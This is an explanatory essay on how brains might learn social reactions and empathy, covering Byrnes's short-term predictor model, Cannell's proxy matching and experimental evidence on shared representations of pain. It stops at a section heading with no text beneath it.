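People blind from birth develop social lives without ever seeing a face. Blind babies smile at a parent's voice and touch within the first months, and blind adults love their families, make friends and feel sorry for people in trouble. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe scanned blind adults for *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind* (2009) and found that stories about what people believe and feel activated the same brain areas as in sighted adults.

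Blind children tend to pass tests of false belief later than sighted children, and they show signs of autism more often. Some of the delay may come from the tests, many of which rely on what a character can see, and some of the autism may come from medical conditions that also cause blindness. But seeing faces may normally help children understand other people, since a child who can't see what others are looking at loses an easy source of information about what they have in mind.

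In *Visual experience is not required for the development of face selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus* (2020), Murty, Teng and colleagues asked congenitally blind adults to feel 3D-printed models of faces and other objects. The faces activated part of the area where sighted people have a face patch, but Arcaro's monkeys, which grew up without seeing faces, had no such patch. The two experiments differ in species, task and experience, and the blind volunteers had presumably touched faces before, at least their own. Connections to other parts of the brain may prepare this area for faces, whether they are seen or touched.

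The most natural explanation for the social lives of blind people is that the inborn channels are redundant. The brain can detect a person from a voice or a caress when it can't see a face, and learning can start from any of these. Deaf children who grow up with sign language are similar evidence that people can do without voices. Hardly any child grows up without touch, so we can't tell from these cases whether people could do without it too.

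Carruthers could explain the evidence from blindness differently. If humans have inborn concepts of other minds that mature by themselves, blind people would develop them whatever their senses supplied. The evidence can't distinguish this explanation from redundant detectors, but it does count against any theory in which caring about others depends on a single face detector. The uncertainty about the superior colliculus is therefore less of a problem for Byrnes's project than it would be if faces were the only input. None of these channels supplies the other person's feeling. A cry comes closest, but even a newborn's response to a cry might only be a response to an unpleasant sound.

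## How learning extends a simple detector to a known person

A face detector responds only while a face is in view, and a voice detector only while someone is speaking. But Ana reacts to Ben even when he is in another city and she has only a text message. Byrnes explains this by proposing that the detector also trains a learning system. The detector makes mistakes, but when it fires, a person is usually nearby and the cortex is usually representing that person in some way. If the learning system picks out the cortical patterns active at those moments, it can respond to the same patterns later, when there is nobody to see or hear.

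### Imprinting

The best-known animal example is filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching and then follows it. That something is nearly always its mother, but goslings without a mother have followed other animals, boots and boxes.

Morton and Johnson modelled their theory of newborn babies partly on experiments that Johnson had done on chicks in the 1980s with the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and others. The researchers hatched chicks in the dark, then showed them either a stuffed hen or a moving red box. Given a choice later, the chicks tended to approach the object they already knew. But chicks that had seen neither object came to prefer the hen within about a day, as long as they had been able to run about. This inborn preference was crude. A stuffed duck attracted the chicks about as well as the hen did, and so did a hen with its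 parts in the wrong places, provided the head and neck were intact.

The team then damaged a small forebrain region on both sides of chicks' brains. These chicks no longer favoured the object they had seen before, and they were worse at recognizing individual hens, but they still preferred a hen to a box. A chick seems to have an inborn bias towards hen-like things and a separate system for learning to recognize a particular hen. In a farmyard, the bias makes it likely that the first thing the chick learns to recognize is its mother.

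Byrnes has sketched how a gosling's brain might imprint, though he warns that he doesn't know the imprinting literature well. In his sketch, a crude detector for mother-like objects sits in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. For a few hours after hatching, whenever this detector fires, it sends a training signal to a learning system elsewhere in the brain, which learns to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. The learning then stops permanently, and from then on the system fires in proportion to how closely the current view resembles the stored one.

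Although genes can't specify what the mother will look like, they can specify where the learning system sends its output. An inborn circuit that receives this output can treat it as "mother" and reward the gosling for staying close, without access to the image that produced it. This avoids the problem of unlabeled concepts, at least for the concept of a mother. But the learning system also picks up the detector's mistakes. If the first mother-like object the gosling sees is a boot, the system will signal "mother" in response to the boot for as long as the system lasts.

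Human attachment is not much like goose imprinting, because people get to know new friends throughout their lives. Byrnes says that, for all he knows, the two have nothing in common. To explain Ana's reaction to Ben, he needs a learning system that can keep adding people.

### The short-term predictor

Byrnes calls this system a short-term predictor. His example is someone who often hears a golfer shout "Fore!" and then, half a second later, gets hit in the face. Before long, the shout alone makes this person flinch. Some learning algorithm in the brain must have found that the shout comes before the blow.

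A short-term predictor has two inputs and one output. One input, the supervisor, carries the signal it learns to predict, in this case the blow. The other, the context, carries information that might help, such as sounds, sights, or the knowledge that one is on a golf course. The output is the prediction, which arrives a fraction of a second before the supervisor signal and so leaves time to flinch. The predictor learns by supervised learning, in which a system receives the correct output after each attempt. This is usually much faster than learning from reward, which only indicates how well the system did.

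The context can contain any number of useless signals, because the algorithm learns from experience which ones are useful. The predictor therefore avoids Turner's objection that genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a particular concept. The genes only have to run a broad bundle of fibres from the cortex to the predictor and connect its supervisor and output to inborn circuits. Byrnes thinks the predictors for social reactions are mostly small clusters of neurons in the amygdala and two neighbouring areas, the lateral septum and the nucleus accumbens, but he hasn't tried to locate them more exactly.

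#### A worked example

The delta rule is one of the simplest rules that a predictor could follow. Each feature of the context has a value x, which is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, and a weight w, which starts at zero. The prediction ŷ is the weighted sum of the active features. When the supervisor's signal y arrives, each weight changes as follows:

w becomes w + a(y − ŷ)x

The learning rate, a, sets how much a single lesson changes the weights. A feature that isn't active has x = 0, so its weight stays the same.

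Suppose Ana has a new colleague called Zoe. The predictor's supervisor is an inborn detector that gives y = 1 when a person is present and y = 0 otherwise. The context has two features, "Zoe" and "this room", and a = 0.2. Ana meets Zoe twice in the room, then once somewhere else, and finally goes into the room when it's empty.

| Event | Prediction ŷ | Signal y | Weight of "Zoe" afterwards | Weight of "this room" afterwards |
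|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe in the room | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Zoe in the room again | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Zoe somewhere else | 0.32 | 1 | 0.456 | 0.32 |
| The room without Zoe | 0.32 | 0 | 0.456 | 0.256 |

After the first two meetings, the predictor can't distinguish Zoe from the room, because they have always appeared together. Meeting Zoe elsewhere raises only the weight of "Zoe", and seeing the room empty lowers only the weight of "this room". If Ana keeps having all three kinds of experience, the first weight will approach 1 and the second will approach 0. After these four events, the thought of Zoe alone already produces an output of 0.456, so the inborn circuit receives nearly half the signal it would get from a person in front of Ana, even though the detector isn't firing.

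With more features, the result depends on whether the supervisor's signal differs between people. Suppose Ana also has a general concept of a person, which is active when she meets Zoe, Ben or anyone else. That concept will end up with most of the weight, because it predicts the detector better than any one name does. The predictor would then respond to people Ana has only read about. Zoe would get a weight of her own only if the signal differed between people, for example by reflecting how much comfort or alarm Ana feels around each of them.

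Real neurons are more complicated than this, and Byrnes guesses that the amygdala's version has two layers instead of one. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed essentially the same learning rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn which events go together. It accounts for an effect called blocking, in which a rat that already expects a shock after a noise learns little about a light that experimenters add to the noise. The noise already predicts the shock, so the error (y − ŷ) is close to zero and the light gains almost no weight. Blocking is good evidence that some learning in the brain depends on prediction errors, though not that the brain has a predictor for the presence of people.

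### When a prediction sets off the reaction

A prediction that someone is near would be of little use if the inborn circuit always waited for the detector to confirm it, so Byrnes adds a switch between two modes. In "override mode", the inborn circuit has good evidence of its own and acts on it, regardless of the predictor's output. In "defer-to-predictor mode", it has no such evidence and uses the predictor's output as if it were the real signal.

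He illustrates this with digestion. Someone who picks up a cracker starts to salivate before it reaches the mouth, because the inborn circuit follows the prediction when there is no evidence either way. Once food arrives, the circuit can detect whether the body is producing enough digestive enzymes and trigger more if it isn't. If enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come, the circuit stops production.

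The switch also affects learning, because the signal selected by the inborn circuit goes back to the predictor as its supervisor. In defer-to-predictor mode, that signal is the predictor's own output, so while the context stays the same, y equals ŷ, the error is zero and no weights change. When the context changes, the newer prediction is used to correct the one just before it. The reaction can then start earlier and earlier, since a thought such as "I'm getting lunch" may already be active on the bus to the restaurant and still be active at the first bite.

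In defer-to-predictor mode, Ana can think about Zoe as often as she likes when no one is there, and Zoe's weight doesn't change. If the inborn circuit instead returned y = 0 during these thoughts, each one would reduce the weight by a fifth, and five would bring it from 0.456 to just under 0.15. People would then stop reacting to their friends within a few days of last seeing them.

But then the empty room in the worked example should not have taught the predictor anything either, unless the inborn circuit overrode it. A full account has to explain when this happens. Byrnes offers a partial answer, using a story from the psychiatrist David Burns's schooldays. Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. On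 Byrnes's reading, the predictor kept triggering fear until an inborn circuit cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening. This override produced a large error, from which the predictor learned that heights were safe.

The story fits the theory well, but it is a single recollection and also fits other explanations, such as Burns gradually realizing he wasn't going to fall. If Byrnes is right that this kind of override requires minutes in an unchanging situation, brief and varied thoughts about a friend would rarely trigger one. That would explain why people can still feel warmly towards someone they haven't seen for ten years.

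### Attention

A predictor can only adjust the weights of features that are active when the training signal arrives. Suppose Ana is planning a holiday in Lisbon when Zoe says hello. If Ana's voice detector fired but she kept thinking about Lisbon, the delta rule would raise the weight of "Lisbon" instead of "Zoe".

Byrnes's solution is that the detector also changes what Ana is thinking about. A sudden voice or a scuttling spider triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes, head and body towards it. He argues that the reflex includes involuntary attention, which turns thoughts towards it too. The higher visual areas of Ana's cortex can represent a beach when she is daydreaming in front of a wall, but when she attends to what she sees, they have to represent something consistent with the signals from her eyes. Her thought can still include causes, consequences and associations, but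 it has to be about what is in front of her. She is therefore probably thinking about Zoe by the time the predictor's weights change.

Loud noises interrupt people's thoughts, so it is plausible that inborn circuits can redirect thinking. Newborns also turn towards faces long before they can know whose faces they are. The proposal is weaker on how the circuits redirect thinking. Byrnes suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine is involved but says he doesn't know the details. His proposal also requires attention to move very quickly, perhaps ten times a second. People don't notice this happening, but that isn't a strong objection because they are bad at noticing gaps in their own attention. In experiments on change blindness, people often miss a large change to a picture if the screen flickers as it happens.

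#### The spider on the exercise bike

A critic told Byrnes that attention isn't selective enough for this job. When a spider appears in a dark corner, the cortex is also representing the corner, the person standing nearby and perhaps the clothes one is wearing, so all of these should become frightening. Byrnes replied that attention goes to the spider, so fewer things are active at once than this suggests. The critic then gave a better example, in which someone is exploring a basement alone and a spider lands on an old exercise bike. The person can hardly attend to the spider without also attending to the bike, yet people don't become afraid of exercise bikes this way.

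Byrnes conceded that his first reply didn't cover this case and agreed that the bike does become slightly frightening. The predictor learns that the bike, the basement and the dim light are each weak evidence of danger. A different bike in a bright gym shares only one of these features, so its effect may be too faint to notice. The effect would be stronger for the same bike in the same basement, or for any bike if spiders jumped out of five different ones over a few months. Each uneventful encounter with a bike would tend to erase what little fear there was. He added that "afraid of the bike" may be the wrong description, because a person in this state would more naturally say they were nervous about another spider jumping out.

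Surroundings do seem to pick up some of the fear. Rats that have had a shock in a particular chamber freeze when experimenters return them to it, even if nothing else happens there. But the delta rule alone doesn't make the effect on the bike small. With a = 0.2 and all weights at zero, a single spider would give the bike a weight of 0.2, the same as the spider gets. Blocking would reduce this. For example, if "spider" already has a weight of 0.9, the error is only 0.1 and the bike gains 0.02. This works only if the cortex recognizes the spider before the alarm arrives, which may not happen when the spider suddenly drops into view.

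Genes may also limit what a predictor can connect. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that later felt sick avoided the flavour, while rats that got a shock avoided the light and noise. Both groups had experienced the same combination of signals, so their brains must have been more ready to link flavour to sickness, and light and noise to pain. A predictor for social reactions could likewise receive more fibres from areas that represent faces and voices than from areas that represent furniture. Byrnes's version of learning from scratch allows this much inborn wiring.

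The conclusion Byrnes accepts is easier to believe when it is applied to people. Many people keep a dead parent's coat or feel a pang when they pass a former partner's street. The coat was there when the parent was, and unlike the room in Ana's office, it may never have appeared alone often enough to lose its emotional effect.

### Cannell's proxy matching

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed a closely related idea that he calls correlation-guided proxy matching and describes as a generalization of imprinting. A proxy is a simple inborn circuit that is active, more or less, when the right kind of thing is present. The brain finds the learned concept whose activity correlates best with the proxy and connects that concept to the drive. After that, it relies on the concept and no longer needs the proxy. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes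 is all you need* presents this idea as part of a proposal to develop AGI that improves on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and love, and to test it in simulated worlds.

Cannell thinks the brain can learn what people are without the proxy, but needs the proxy to identify which of the many things it has learned about should affect a drive. Babies hear so much speech that any good learning system would form a model of it, even without an inborn speech detector, which might at most speed up the learning.

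In an exchange with Byrnes, he raised a difficulty for both of their theories. Suppose someone wants to train an accurate cat detector on a set of pictures, but the only labels come from a crude program that is often wrong. A flexible learner may copy the program's mistakes. A baby is in a similar position, because an inborn face detector that responds to three dark blobs on a pale oval will sometimes respond to an electrical socket.

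Cannell answers that the learner starts with groups the cortex has already formed, rather than raw pictures. The cortex groups similar things together as it learns to predict what it will see. If the learner has to stay close to one of these groups, a few wrong labels do little harm, because no group consists of cats and a random selection of other objects. The finished detector can then reject a stuffed toy that the crude program would have mistaken for a cat, even if the training examples included no stuffed toys. By the same reasoning, a baby's concept of a person comes from things that move, talk and pick the baby up, so it should exclude sockets, which do none of these. This seems a good answer for occasional mistakes, but it wouldn't help a gosling whose only mother-like object is a boot, because its only example would be wrong.

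Byrnes largely agrees with Cannell, but in his version the proxy can keep sending signals to the inborn circuits alongside the trained predictor, and its influence may or may not fade with age. Cannell thinks the proxy has to hand over to the predictor. Once the learned concept is more accurate than the proxy, the proxy can only add errors. A handover also explains why an animal that imprinted on the wrong object doesn't correct itself when the right one turns up. The chick experiments suggest that any handover is gradual. Chicks that had imprinted on the red box shifted towards the stuffed hen over the following day, so the inborn bias was still affecting them after the learning. Human babies fit Cannell's version somewhat better, since their early tracking of faces fades within a couple of months. A drawback of a complete handover is that no outside signal would be left to correct the connection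 if the learned concept later changed.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about where the proxy is. Cannell asked why the amygdala couldn't contain both the proxy and the learner. Byrnes replied that visual signals pass through at least one stage of random mixing on their way to the amygdala. A learner can cope with this because it learns from experience how to use each input, but a fixed circuit can't. He therefore puts the proxy in the brainstem, although the recordings from adult macaques suggest that, in primates at least, the proxy may get its input through the visual cortex.

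### A response without a feeling to respond to

Whichever version is right, this kind of learning can explain how Ana has a social reaction to someone who isn't there. When she reads Ben's name, her concept of Ben becomes active, and the predictor triggers some of the same reactions his face and voice would have. The predictor connects her knowledge of English and of Ben to the drive, so that connection doesn't have to be inborn.

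But the predictor gives the inborn circuits no information about how Ben feels. In the worked example, the thought of Zoe produces 0.456 whether Ana pictures her laughing or in tears, because the detector that set the weight responded to her face in either mood. If Ben had written that his scan was clear, the predictor would have reacted to his name the same way. More training wouldn't change this, because a predictor learns to reproduce its supervisor's signal, and this supervisor only indicates that a person is near.

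Using a different inborn detector as the supervisor helps a little. A predictor trained on the sound of crying might learn to respond to whatever usually goes with crying, but Ben's message is silent, and he may not have cried at all. To react differently when Ben is frightened than when he is relieved, Ana's brain needs a supervisor that reliably distinguishes fear from relief. Her inborn circuits do receive signals that distinguish the two, but those signals come from her own body and concern her own fear and relief.

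## Evidence that brains use their own feelings to represent the feelings of others

If Ben's message activated some of the circuitry for Ana's own fear, her inborn circuits would get a signal that depends on how Ben feels. According to the simulation hypothesis, people represent another person's state of mind this way, by producing something like it in themselves.

### What the theories predict

Philosophers proposed simulation in the 1980s as an alternative to "theory theory", which holds that people understand each other by applying a commonsense theory of the mind. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two travellers who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour late for their flights. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96% chose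 the second man. Theory theory holds that they applied a rule they already knew, perhaps that near misses hurt more, whereas simulation theory holds that they imagined being each traveller and noticed how they would feel, without needing a rule.

According to the encyclopedia article *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese were the first to draw an important connection between simulation and mirror neurons, in 1998. Researchers had recently discovered these cells in a part of the macaque cortex that helps plan movements. A typical mirror neuron fires when the monkey grasps food and when it sees someone else do so. It doesn't fire at the sight of the food alone, or when someone mimes the action with nothing to grasp. Gallese and Goldman suggested that such cells might help an observer infer the goal of an action, by trying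 out a goal and checking whether it would lead to that action. They thought mirror neurons might be only a primitive forerunner of human mind-reading. But they still counted the neurons as evidence for simulation theory, because it predicts that mind-reading involves some mimicry of the other person's state, and theory theory doesn't.

Gallese and Goldman were mostly concerned with goals and decisions. Preston and de Waal (2002), in *Empathy*, applied a similar idea to feelings. In their perception-action model, perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which then trigger bodily reactions such as a faster heartbeat. The model is meant to cover many species and to explain simple behaviour, like the spread of alarm through a group, as well as human empathy. It predicts stronger reactions when the other individual is familiar, when the signs of distress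 are obvious and when the observer has been through something similar. Preston and de Waal report all three effects in humans and other animals. These effects only weakly support the model, though, because almost any theory that gives learning a role would predict them.

The encyclopedia article notes that "simulation" has become a blanket term for many distinct approaches. Gallese and Goldman's account requires people to use the mimicked state to find out what someone else is thinking. Preston and de Waal's account also covers a bird that catches its neighbour's alarm without working out anything about the neighbour. Byrnes's theory requires even less, only a brief, partial activation of Ana's own fear that an inborn circuit can detect.

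All three imply that some of the same neurons should respond to a feeling in oneself and in someone else. They also imply that changing how someone feels pain should change how they respond to other people's pain. Most of the experiments are about pain, because researchers can deliver it in measured doses.

### What brain scans can and can't show

In the best-known early experiment, in 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat next to the scanner. Both had electrodes on one hand, and a coloured arrow showed which of them was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. Parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas that respond to the unpleasantness of pain, became active whether the woman or her partner received the painful shock. Areas that register where and how a stimulus touches the body responded only when she received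 it herself. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed stronger responses to their partner's pain.

The women didn't see their partner's face, only the arrow and his hand. This makes the experiment a fairly good model of Ana's situation, since the arrow, like Ben's message, means nothing to someone who hasn't learned what it stands for. *The social brain*, a 2010 review, similarly notes that in humans, just knowing that someone is in pain can be enough.

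Other scans found overlaps for disgust, touch, and both pleasant and unpleasant tastes. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) concludes that the brain has no single empathy network, and that the areas involved depend on which feeling is shared.

But two conditions can activate the same spot on a scan without activating any of the same neurons. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond only to one's own pain and the other half only to someone else's. The voxel will become active in both conditions, as it would if every neuron responded to both.

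The insula and cingulate are also poor places to look for overlap, because they respond to many other things. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 scanning studies in which these two areas were among those most often active in tasks of all kinds. The parts of the cingulate that seem to encode pain can be active even in people born unable to feel pain. Overlap in these areas might only mean that a painful shock is important, whoever gets it.

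Krishnan and colleagues therefore compared patterns of activity across the whole brain. They applied painful heat at three temperatures to the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers. They also showed the volunteers photographs of injuries to other people's hands and feet, and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. For felt pain, the researchers used a pattern from earlier work that distinguishes pain from things like warmth, social rejection and the memory of pain. For observed pain, they trained a program to find the pattern that best predicted each volunteer's rating of how bad the injuries were, and tested it on volunteers it hadn't been trained on.

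Each pattern was accurate for its own kind of pain but unreliable for the other. The felt-pain pattern was stronger for the hottest stimulus than for the mildest in every volunteer, and the observed-pain pattern distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest just as accurately. But the felt-pain pattern picked out the worse of two observed injuries only 32% of the time, and the observed-pain pattern picked out the hotter stimulus 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (50%). The two patterns were almost uncorrelated (r = –0.03), and they were also distinct in a further experiment. The observed-pain pattern relied on areas that are active when people think about others' thoughts and intentions.

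This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing an injury produces a fainter copy of the whole experience of pain, but weaker evidence against partial sharing. A pattern built to predict one kind of pain as accurately as possible will give the most weight to the signals that best predict it, and averaging over many neurons could easily hide a few shared ones. The volunteers were also looking at photographs of strangers' limbs, whereas Singer's volunteers knew that someone they loved was getting a shock beside them.

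Researchers still disagree about what the scans mean. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes two challenges to the old consensus. Some critics say the shared activity represents something more general than pain, such as arousal or unpleasantness, and others say there are no shared representations of pain at all. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses after meditation training* (2026) reports that among 54 people, the detailed patterns of activity for felt and observed pain resembled each other in the insula and cingulate. This is compatible with Krishnan and colleagues' findings. Two patterns can be alike because both experiences are unpleasant, even if neither pattern can be used to measure the intensity of the other experience.

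### Changing one's own pain

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tried to overcome the limits of scanning by reducing people's own pain. They gave 49 of 102 volunteers an inactive pill and told them it was a powerful painkiller. All the volunteers then received electric shocks in a scanner and watched another person in the room receive them. As expected, the placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful, by 0.79 standard deviations. They also rated the other person's shocks as less painful, by 0.52 standard deviations, and watching as less unpleasant, by 0.44, even though the researchers had explicitly told them that the other person's pain was unchanged. Activity in the placebo group's cingulate and left anterior insula was lower both when they received shocks and when they watched.

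Placebo painkillers work partly through the brain's opioids, the natural chemicals that morphine mimics. In a second experiment, 50 people got the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Naltrexone removed the placebo's effect on both their own pain and their empathy.

These results are more informative than an overlap on a scan, but they can be explained without shared neurons. A volunteer who finds the shocks mild may conclude that they can't be hurting the other person much. The volunteer would still be using their own experience as a guide to someone else's, which is simulation in a loose sense, but they could be doing it through deliberate judgement rather than pain circuitry. The lower unpleasantness ratings don't show which explanation is right, because watching someone get a shock that seems harmless is less upsetting.

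Later experiments from the same Vienna laboratory narrowed down what people might share with someone in pain. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, found that a placebo painkiller also dulled unpleasant touch, both felt and observed, but naltrexone reversed the effect only for pain. So some of the placebo's effect is general, while the part that involves opioids seems specific to pain. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, made volunteers believe that a painkiller was working on their right hand. This didn't reduce their responses to pictures of injured right hands any more than to injured left hands. As in Singer's experiment, people seem to share how bad the pain is rather than where it is.

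To keep expectations from affecting the results, researchers can give people a drug without telling them what it does. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 volunteers naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. The volunteers believed that both were contrast agents for the scanner. They rated their own pain as lower on naltrexone and found the other person's pain less unpleasant to watch, even though blocking the body's own painkillers should have made the shocks hurt more and increased empathy. Naltrexone didn't significantly change how long they could keep a hand in cold water or how much they thought the other person was hurting.

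Braunstein and colleagues argue that the two kinds of pain moved together, as they would if they shared a mechanism. They did, but a result in the opposite direction from the prediction shouldn't count for much, especially when the effects are this small (0.43 and 0.36 standard deviations) in a sample of this size. The scans also failed for technical reasons, so the only data are what people reported. The authors acknowledge that the placebo studies of empathy all come from their own laboratory and have not been replicated elsewhere, although another group has reported similar effects of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol).

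### Recordings from neurons

Researchers have to put electrodes in the brain to find out whether individual neurons respond both to one's own pain and to the pain of others. In humans, they can do this only in patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons. In the 1990s, neurosurgeons studying such a patient found a cell in the cingulate that responded both when they pricked the patient's finger and when the patient watched someone else's finger being pricked. For two decades, this cell was much of the direct evidence that mirror neurons for pain exist.

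Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for such cells systematically. They recorded from electrodes in the cingulate cortex of 17 rats while each rat watched another get shocks to its feet, felt a painful laser pulse on its own paw or tail, or heard a tone that had previously come with shocks. The tone helped distinguish cells that respond to pain from cells that respond to anything alarming.

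The researchers could follow 84 cells through all three situations. Of these, 59 responded to the other rat's shock, and 28 of the 59 also responded to the rat's own pain. Only 3 of those 28 also responded to the frightening tone. Another 11 cells responded to the other rat's shock and to the tone but not to the rat's own pain. So the cingulate seems to contain some cells that connect another rat's distress with pain and a smaller number that connect it with fear, rather than producing just one general alarm signal. However, the researchers recorded responses to the tone a day after the others, and some cells may have drifted away from the electrodes overnight, which would make responses to the tone look rarer than they are.

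Carrillo and colleagues then tested whether the cells encode both kinds of pain in the same way. They trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the activity of 69 cells. Without further training, the program could also estimate the intensity of the laser on the rat's own skin, and its estimates correlated with the real values at 0.66. Krishnan and colleagues didn't get this result with human brain scans. That may be because each voxel mixes cells that respond to both kinds of pain with cells that don't, since the two were intermingled in the rats.

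When the researchers trained a program in the other direction, on the rat's own pain, it couldn't estimate the other rat's pain (r = 0.13) unless they restricted it to the 11 cells that clearly responded to both. Many of the neurons that best track a rat's own pain must therefore not respond to the pain of others. This difference is probably useful. If the two kinds of pain produced identical activity, a brain couldn't distinguish its own pain from another's, and Ana would think that she was the one who was ill.

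Finally, the researchers injected six other rats with a drug that temporarily silenced the area. While watching another rat get shocks, these rats froze much less than eight rats given salt water, but they froze just as much at the frightening tone. So the area is necessary for catching another rat's distress, though not for fear in general. The drug silenced every cell nearby, so we can't tell whether the shared cells in particular were responsible.

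#### The human insula

Similar recordings from humans are much more limited. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* (Soyman, Bruls and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from seven epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the insula. The patients watched two-second films of a woman's face as she got a shock or her hand as a belt struck it, and rated how much pain she was in. At 27 of 85 recording sites, activity rose with the rating, though only once the pain seemed at least moderate. In three patients, finer wires picked up 28 single neurons, eight of which fired more when the patient thought the pain was worse.

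These recordings confirm that neurons in the insula fire in response to someone else's pain, which blood oxygen measurements alone can't show. Some sites responded to the hand but not the face and others did the reverse, even within one patient, so the activity is unlikely to be a simple signal that something important is happening. But the patients felt no pain during the experiment, so nobody knows whether the same neurons would have responded to their own pain. Soyman and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the activity is specific to pain. *Intracranial EEG signals disentangle multi-areal neural dynamics of vicarious pain perception* (2024) adds that seeing others in pain changes how activity in the insula, cingulate and amygdala rises and falls together, but this evidence also covers only observed pain.

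#### Pain that passes between mice

In mice, another animal's pain can change how much the observer's own body hurts. Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021), in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain and analgesia*, injected one paw of a mouse with a substance that causes painful inflammation, then put the mouse with a healthy companion for an hour. Sukel (2021) reports in *I Feel Your Pain* that the companion became more sensitive to touch in both hind paws for about four hours. Relief also spread, since mice with inflamed paws became less sensitive after spending time with another inflamed mouse that had received morphine.

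The researchers used light to switch off the connections from the cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation. Companions then picked up much less of the injured mice's pain, while the injured mice were in as much pain as before. Switching these connections on made the companions' sensitivity last for days. The connections made no difference when a mouse learned to fear a place by watching another mouse get shocks there, which depended instead on a pathway from the cingulate to the amygdala. Byrnes expects to find some of his short-term predictors for social reactions in the nucleus accumbens and amygdala, although many theories of motivation involve these areas.

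Smith and colleagues probably provide the clearest demonstration that a specific circuit can transfer something of one animal's state to another, but it is less clear that the second mouse represents the first one's pain. The researchers suspect that mice pick up the pain by smell, and an odour could make a mouse more sensitive without giving it any information about its companion. Smell also can't explain how Ana could sense Ben's fear over the telephone.

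### Why shared neurons don't prove simulation

A neuron that responds to pain in oneself and in others might not be simulating anything. Carrillo and colleagues themselves suggest a simple way it could arise. When a rat gets a shock, it feels pain and hears itself squeak and jump. The cells for pain and the cells for those sounds are active together, so the connections between them get stronger, and later another rat's squeak activates the pain cells. In support of this, rats react strongly to another rat's shocks only if they've had shocks themselves. If so, the squeak might work like any other warning that has come before pain. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has developed a broader account in which ordinary learning produces mirror neurons.

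One test would be to vary the observing rat's safety. If its cingulate responds less when it has good reason to feel safe, the response probably reflects its own danger, whereas an equally strong response is more likely to be tracking the other rat. The 2019 recordings hint at the second possibility. The cells responded vigorously even though the rats froze unusually little, apparently because the setting didn't remind them of their earlier shocks. But the experiment wasn't designed to vary safety.

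In *Mirror neurons and action observation*, Csibra raises a related problem by questioning whether mirror neurons involve simulation at all. He argues that other parts of the brain may first work out what someone is doing, and that the motor system then uses the answer to predict the next movement. In that case, mirror neurons would reflect an understanding that they did not help produce. Similarly, Ana might use what she knows about illness to work out that Ben is afraid, and only then become afraid herself.

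The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok made the most sustained attack, in a 2009 paper listing eight problems with the theory and in his 2014 book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*. He pointed out that nobody had shown that monkeys stop understanding actions when they lose their mirror neurons. Strokes can leave people unable to produce speech but still able to understand it fairly well, which would be surprising if they understood speech by simulating it. People also understand actions they could never perform, such as a bird taking off. Hickok thinks mirror neurons more likely help an animal choose its own movements in response to what others do.

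Defenders had some evidence that the neurons respond to the meaning of an action and not just its appearance. Many of these neurons fire when a hand reaches behind a screen where the monkey knows there is food, or when the monkey only hears someone crack a peanut. This doesn't answer Hickok, because the neurons could be getting the meaning from elsewhere. A better reply is that disrupting motor areas with magnetic pulses can make people somewhat worse at judging actions, so these areas seem to contribute something. Giacomo Rizzolatti, whose laboratory discovered mirror neurons, and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia replied in 2010 that mirror neurons provide one of several ways to understand an action, an understanding "from the inside". This seems more plausible than the original claim but is much harder to test.

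Hickok's examples are mostly about actions, but the few people born unable to feel pain provide a comparable test for pain. If recognizing pain in others required simulating it, these people should be very bad at recognizing it. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2006 and found that they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. But when they watched films of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they tended to underestimate the pain, and their estimates depended heavily on how empathic they were in general.

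So people can learn to recognize pain from a face or a cry without simulation. Simulation may help more when people have to imagine what something feels like, as with Ben's message, which contains no face or voice. But these patients could feel fear and sadness, so they may have been simulating another unpleasant feeling in place of pain.

### Does sharing a feeling make anyone care?

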